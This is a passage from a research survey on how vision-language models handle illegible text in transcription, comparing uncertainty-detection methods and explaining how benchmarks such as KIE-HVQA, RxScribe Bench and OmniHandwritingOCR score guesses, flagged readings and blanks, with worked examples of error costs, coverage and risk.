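The improvement is large, but a 10% limit is loose for payments. The system could accept about 2,500 of the roughly 5,100 fields extracted from the real invoices, and up to 250 of the accepted values could be wrong. The paper doesn't report how many fields the system could accept at a limit of 1% or less.

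Only 52% to 64% of the extracted values were right to begin with. Many of the errors probably had nothing to do with legibility. For example, a model may have mistaken the total before tax for the total after it. Checking a value's position helps catch that kind of error, but not a misread smudged digit in the right place. Checking that the amounts add up doesn't help either if the model worked out the digit from the total. Comparing the value with the output of an ordinary OCR program is more promising for smudges, because that program relies less on which text is likely.

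### What each method costs and where it points

| Method | Extra cost | Does it locate the doubtful word? | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Training on pages with known text, then almost nothing | Yes | Unusual readings where a common one is usually right |
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing, if the service provides them | Yes, to the token | Wrong words that the model finds very likely |
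| Probes | Labelled answers and access to the model's internal states | No, they judge a whole answer | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of document |
| Several views of one image | 4.5 times the running time for five views | No, they judge the whole crop | Errors that appear in every view |
| Several models | A full run for each model | Yes, where the texts differ | Errors that the models share |
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | Only if the model rates each word or field | Errors made with high confidence |
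| Outside checks | Labelled documents, an OCR program and a second model | To the field, not the character | Believable values in the usual place |

The choice of method depends partly on who runs the model. The human rights archive in Uruguay uses only local models, so it could read a model's token probabilities or train the model to tag doubtful words. A clinic that buys transcription from a company may get only the finished text and whatever confidence scores the service reports. It could still send the most important pages to a second service and compare the results.

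Most of these methods are poor at detecting omissions, because a skipped paragraph leaves no low-probability tokens and no words to rate. Comparing the transcript with another model's would reveal the omission, unless the other model skipped the same paragraph.

A method that judges a whole answer works best on short fields. If it withholds an entire page because of one doubtful name, the archivist loses hundreds of good words and still doesn't know which name to check. Cutting the page into lines or fields first would reduce the problem, but it would take more runs and give the model less context for each reading.

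### Newer models

The most recent evidence comes from related tasks. The study closest to transcription, *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), introduces a test of 8,398 blurred or low-resolution images of text from real video. Tang and Shin report that modern vision-language models consistently struggle with such text.

Tang and Shin also trained their own model to use context when reading illegible text. It matched much larger models overall and outperformed them on text of 20 pixels or less. Better guesses are useful for smart glasses, where the wearer can often look again. In a stored record, better guesses would make the remaining errors harder to notice unless the model also marked them.

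Stated confidence now varies widely between companies' models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name a text's author and state their confidence. Claude models tended to understate theirs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% on average and was right 5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3.1% for one version of Gemini 4.

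These results suggest that current models may be less overconfident than those of 2024. But a model can make few confident mistakes just by rarely stating high confidence. In a transcription pipeline, that would send many correct words to a person for checking. Recognising an author's style is also very different from reading smudged text, so a company would need to measure calibration on its own documents.

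*Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models handle ambiguous images better than earlier ones, but often hallucinate because they follow instructions too strictly. An instruction to transcribe everything on a partly unreadable page could therefore lead a model to invent text.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) describes a test that would suit transcription well. The test blurs selected text in scientific figures. Sometimes the rest of the figure reveals the missing text, as when matching colours identify a label in the legend, and sometimes nothing does. The two kinds of blur look alike, so a model can't choose the right response from the damage alone. It has to work out whether the context determines the missing text, as it does for "ch█st pain" but not for "BP 1█0/80".

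## How the tests score a guess, a mark and a blank

Suppose damage hides the "ti" in "Beautiful" and a model still writes the whole word. KIE-HVQA, the test of hidden characters on cards and receipts, counts this as an error because the letters are unrecognisable. It would be the right answer in MMTR-Bench, a test from *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (2026) in which the model is told to use the surrounding context to reconstruct text hidden by black boxes. Blur-OCR, the test for doubt tags, also counts the word as correct.

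### Seven designs compared

| Test | Source of the damage | Who decides what is readable | What the model may write | Wrong guess | Flagged guess | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIE-HVQA, He and colleagues | Added blur and covering | AI models, with manual checks | A tag for partly covered characters, a space for unrecognisable ones | Costs edits | Right if the character is recognisable, otherwise an error | Right if the character is unrecognisable, otherwise an error |
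| RxScribe Bench, Somil and colleagues | Real handwriting | Two annotators and a reviewer | Values or empty fields | Little or no credit, and lower precision | No category | A miss in a hard field, right in an empty one |
| Blur-OCR, Guan and colleagues | Added blur, noise and covering | Nobody; a program finds the model's errors | Tags around doubtful text | An error | An error, with credit for the tag | An error, with credit if a tag is next to the gap |
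| FaithC4, Lee and colleagues | Altered but legible letters | Everything is readable by design | The document's text only | One word error | No category | One word error |
| Berrutti pages, Gardella and colleagues | Real microfilm damage | Whoever wrote the reference text | "[ilegible]" for unreadable text | Costs edits | Costs extra edits for the flag | Costs edits |
| *OmniHandwritingOCR* | Real handwriting | Existing labels, or experts correcting a model's draft | Text and formulas only | Costs edits | Costs extra edits for the flag | Costs edits |
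| Word crops, Gong and colleagues | Photographs with no added damage | Labels give a reading for every word | A checking program may withhold a word | An error among the released words | No category | Reported separately from errors |

KIE-HVQA gives credit for leaving out an unrecognisable character, while RxScribe Bench counts a blank in a hard field as a miss. These rules don't strictly contradict each other, because a person managed to read every hard field in RxScribe Bench. But the model isn't given the labels, so when text is smeared it has to predict whether an annotator would call it recoverable.

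*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* addresses this problem by making the correct response depend on the rest of the figure, not on how bad the blur looks. GPT-4o proposes which words to blur, and annotators confirm or replace its choices.

Cleaning the output before scoring can also remove signs of doubt. Tang and Shin, who tested models on blurred text from video, strip punctuation before comparing words. This would delete a question mark after a doubtful word and turn "[illegible]" into "illegible", which would be scored like any other wrong word. In their main prompt, they tell the model to output nothing if no text is legible, but that doesn't help with partly legible images.

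The tests also differ in how they treat a whole page that a model refuses or fails to transcribe. Lee and colleagues drop such pages from the main comparison, which left only 255 of the 500 Chinese pages for one small model, Gemma4-E2B. Somil and colleagues give zero to any output that doesn't fit the schema. Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 each received three zeros this way, all for the largest image in the set. Models may also refuse for reasons unrelated to legibility. Tang and Shin left out Anthropic's models because those models decline to reproduce the long copyrighted book passages in the test.

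### When a guess is worth making

Suppose that a correct reading earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong reading costs c points. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero, the score for a blank, only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

A model should guess only if the odds of being right are better than c to 1. The table applies this rule to two earlier examples, the smudged dose ("50 mg", 97% likely) and the missing blood pressure digit ("120", 45% likely).

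| Cost of a wrong reading (c) | Guess if the chance of being right exceeds | Smudged dose | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Guess | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | Guess | Leave blank |
| 4 | 80% | Guess | Leave blank |
| 99 | 99% | Leave blank | Leave blank |

Word error rate corresponds to the first row, because a wrong word and a missing word each count as one error. Always guessing therefore gives a model the best score, even when each guess has almost no chance of being right.

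The correctness score in RxScribe Bench has a higher threshold. It combines precision and recall, and the formula simplifies to:

F = 2 × credit / (fields filled in + fields with a value)

When a model fills in one more field that has a value, the denominator always rises by 1, but the numerator rises by 2 only if the answer is right. The expected score therefore rises only if p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than F/2, half the current score. For GPT-5.6, which scored 68.1%, the threshold is about 34%, as if a wrong value lost half a point. But the same benchmark's main score for hard fields gives no points for a skipped field or a completely wrong one, so its threshold is zero. Training a model to improve the first score could therefore make it more cautious than training it to improve the second.

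The same calculation applies to the tags in Blur-OCR. At the trained model's F1 of 0.685, an extra tag improves the score only if the word has more than about a 34% chance of being wrong, so a model that tagged words to maximize F1 would not tag a dose that had a 25% chance of being wrong.

A test can also deduct points for a blank, for example because someone would have to find the original page. If it deducts b points, the threshold becomes (c − b)/(1 + c). With c at 4 and b at 0.5, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace this trade-off to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rules for weighing errors against refusals to answer.

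Allowing flagged guesses adds an option between a blank and an unflagged guess. Suppose a correct flagged guess earns 0.8 points, because someone still has to check it, and a wrong one loses 0.5, because the reader was warned. If an unflagged error loses 4 points and a blank loses none, the best policy is to leave a blank when the chance of being right is below about 38%, flag the guess between 38% and 95%, and write it without a flag above 95%. This policy would flag the blood pressure reading but not the dose. The exact limits depend on these invented scores, but a flag is most useful for readings that are neither hopeless nor nearly certain.

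### The error rate for one missing name

When a name such as "Pérez" is badly faded on the page but included in the reference text, character error rate can penalize a mark more than an invented name. Gardella and colleagues keep punctuation when they calculate error rates, so the brackets in a mark count as characters.

| Output in place of "Pérez" | Edits | Added character error rate |
|---|---|---|
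| Gómez | 3 | 0.15% |
| Pérez [?] | 4 | 0.20% |
| Any other five-letter name | At most 5 | At most 0.25% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0.25% |
| Gómez [?] | 7 | 0.35% |
| [ilegible] | 9 | 0.45% |

The mark needs three times as many edits as "Gómez". Even the correct name with a question mark needs more edits than the wrong name without one. A single-symbol mark would need 5 edits, still more than "Gómez".

The result reverses if the person who wrote the reference couldn't read the name either and wrote "[ilegible]". The mark then counts as 0 edits and "Gómez" as 9. A model's score for the same output therefore depends on how well that person could read the page.

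### Recovering text or leaving a gap

Somil and colleagues count blanks in hard fields as misses because a person recovered the information, and a useful system should too. A prescription with no drug name is little use to a pharmacist, and a historian searching for Pérez won't find a page where the name was left blank. Ignoring blanks would also let a model improve its score by skipping difficult fields. Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, by a tiny margin, on the hard fields it answered, but it answered the fewest and fell to third of four when skipped fields counted as zero.

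Gong and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that a fluent wrong reading can do more harm than a missing one in records that people rely on. Their argument depends on a clerk, a stronger recogniser or something similar dealing with the withheld words. If an archive never checks its gaps, those words are lost.

On prescriptions, none of the four models earned more than about 63% of the possible credit for the hard fields it answered. If a wrong value loses twice as many points as a right one gains, the guessing threshold is 67%. All four models would then score higher by leaving every hard field blank, assuming that lost credit represents wrong answers. They could score higher still by answering only the fields they were most likely to get right, but that requires a reliable measure of their uncertainty.

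As a compromise, Guan and colleagues keep the guess and tag it, which works only if later software keeps the tag. Even when tagged, the guess can influence what a person sees, just as suggested phrases influenced what people heard in Fraser's experiments with recordings.

Neither rule suits every word. A guess at an ordinary word in a search index does little harm, but a guessed dose, or a guessed name in a court file, could do a lot. The penalty for an error should depend on the word and on how people will use it.

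### Artificial damage and imperfect references

Researchers can easily get an exact reference by adding damage to a clean page, but the damage may be too mild. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate the real scans in a contest on document tasks. The researchers matched the resolution and added a similar stamp and header. Very common words made up 34.9% of the text in a typical clean document, 23.7% of the OCR text from the imitations and 15.3% of the OCR text from the real scans. By this measure, the imitations reproduced only a little over half of the damage.

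On the imitation scans, the system's combined score fell from 0.825 to 0 when it used text from Tesseract, but only to 0.756 when a vision-language model transcribed the pages. The paper attributes the vision-language model's problems on the real scans to dirtier images, longer documents and identifiers that a model can't work out from convention. Tests with artificial damage may therefore make a model look safer than it is on text that it can't infer from its knowledge of language.

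A model can also lose marks for correctly reporting illegible text when the reference was made from a clean page. *PureDocBench*, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), has 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally damaged version and a recaptured version meant to reflect real conditions. Two annotators examined 492 long pages and found 83 whose recaptured text they couldn't reliably check, although the clean versions were readable. Removing those 83 pages raised the scores of all 51 models on recaptured pages, by an average of 2.32 points.

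Labels can also depend on what the annotator already knows. Someone familiar with local drug brands might recover a name from a few strokes and label it "Partial", while someone else would find nothing usable. For *OmniHandwritingOCR*, experts labelled the newly collected student work by correcting a model's draft. The draft could have influenced how they read unclear strokes, although two rounds of checking and a rule to preserve students' mistakes should have reduced this risk.

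### Small samples and runaway outputs

RxScribe Bench has only about 580 distinct hard fields, so each model's score on them has a standard error of roughly two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 on those fields by 1.8 points. Some of the error cancels out when the two scores are compared, because both models read the same fields. But fields on one prescription usually share the same handwriting, so they provide less evidence than 580 independent examples would. The ranking of the two models could easily change with another set of prescriptions.

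A few extreme outputs can also decide a ranking. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested models on the script used for Hindi. On blurred text, DeepSeek-OCR had a median character error rate of 1.50% but a mean of 73.65%, because about 2% of its outputs were catastrophic failures. Unlimited-OCR had a worse median, 2.40%, but a better mean, 6.42%. Its software blocks repeated phrases, which limits the length of failed outputs. The median may be the better guide for a library that can detect and rerun failed pages, but an automatic pipeline without that check would keep the failed outputs.

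### Rankings in OmniHandwritingOCR

The test material can change a ranking as much as the scoring rule can. *OmniHandwritingOCR* tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwritten English, Chinese and mathematics. The table gives average text similarity for four of the systems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Material | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Nanonets-OCR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 70.8 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
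| Chinese text | 76.2 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| Single-line formulas | 93.6 | 63.1 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Multi-line formulas, easy | 88.8 | 71.7 | 79.6 | 64.8 |
| Multi-line formulas, medium | 68.7 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 62.0 |
| Multi-line formulas, hard | 43.5 | 55.8 | 50.5 | 41.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best overall score, but Kimi-VL was much better at transcribing short formulas, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the strongest on long derivations. On Chinese text, the leader depended on the metric. Qwen3-VL-8B was slightly ahead on similarity, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lower character error rate (10.4% against 11.9%).

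The researchers chose the public images by running Qwen2.5-VL-72B on about 160,000 and keeping 46,000 that it read poorly. This puts that model at a disadvantage on the public material, which includes all the single-line formulas, so part of its 30-point deficit to Kimi-VL may come from the selection.

For the new multi-line formulas, GPT-4o's errors made up half of the difficulty score. GPT-4o's similarity score fell from 61.2 on the medium formulas to 29.6 on the hard ones, the largest drop of any system. The hard formulas are also longer and more complex, so selecting them partly by GPT-4o's errors doesn't explain the whole drop, but it does make the comparison with other models unfair.

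The benchmark counts it as an error when a model corrects a student's mistake, which suits a teacher who wants to see what the student wrote. But the penalty depends only on the number of edits.

### Scoring by coverage and risk

Instead of fixing one cost for errors, researchers can report how much a system answers and how often those answers are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two measures, which for single readings amount to:

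coverage = readings released / all readings

risk = wrong readings released / readings released

A system can usually lower its risk by releasing less, so neither figure means much without the other. Users who know what an error costs them can combine the two:

average score = coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × risk)

Gong and colleagues' check for the small model LLaVA-Phi3 released 89.5% of the words, and 23.3% of those were not exactly right. Without the check, the model would have released every word, and about 30% would have been wrong.

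| Cost of a wrong word (c) | Release every word | Use the check | Release nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0 |

The check is worth using when the penalty for a wrong word is more than about 0.15 points. At a penalty of 4 points, however, releasing nothing scores better than using the check, because releasing words raises the score only if the risk of error is below 20%. A stricter version of the check, which released 67.7% of the words, might meet that limit, but the researchers don't report how many of those words were exactly right.

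When researchers don't know how heavily to penalise a wrong reading, they can vary the threshold for releasing a reading and plot risk against coverage. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarises the plot by the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. The area makes it easy to compare methods, but a hospital needs to see the part of the curve where errors are rare enough for its use.

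### Counting the facts that matter

Coverage and risk still weight all words equally unless researchers calculate them separately for important facts. Gardella and colleagues propose marking names, dates and identifiers in the reference and scoring those directly. Their later study with Mariño did this for the Uruguayan archive, and FinCriticalED did something similar for amounts and other facts in financial documents. Both measure the share of facts a system gets right, so a wrong name, a marked gap and an omission all score zero, which again makes guessing the best policy.

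The tests would remove this incentive if they also measured the share of released facts that are wrong. In an invented example, a set of pages contains 100 names. System A gives a reading for every name and gets 90 right. System B gives 85 readings, gets 84 right and marks the other 15 as illegible.

| System | Names right | Coverage | Risk | Score if a wrong name costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100% | 10% | 50 |
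| B | 84 | 85% | 1.2% | 80 |

A scores higher if the test counts only correct names, but B scores higher if the penalty for a wrong name is more than two thirds of the credit for a correct one. Names that appear nowhere on the page should also count as wrong, so that adding a twelfth prisoner to a list of eleven lowers the score.
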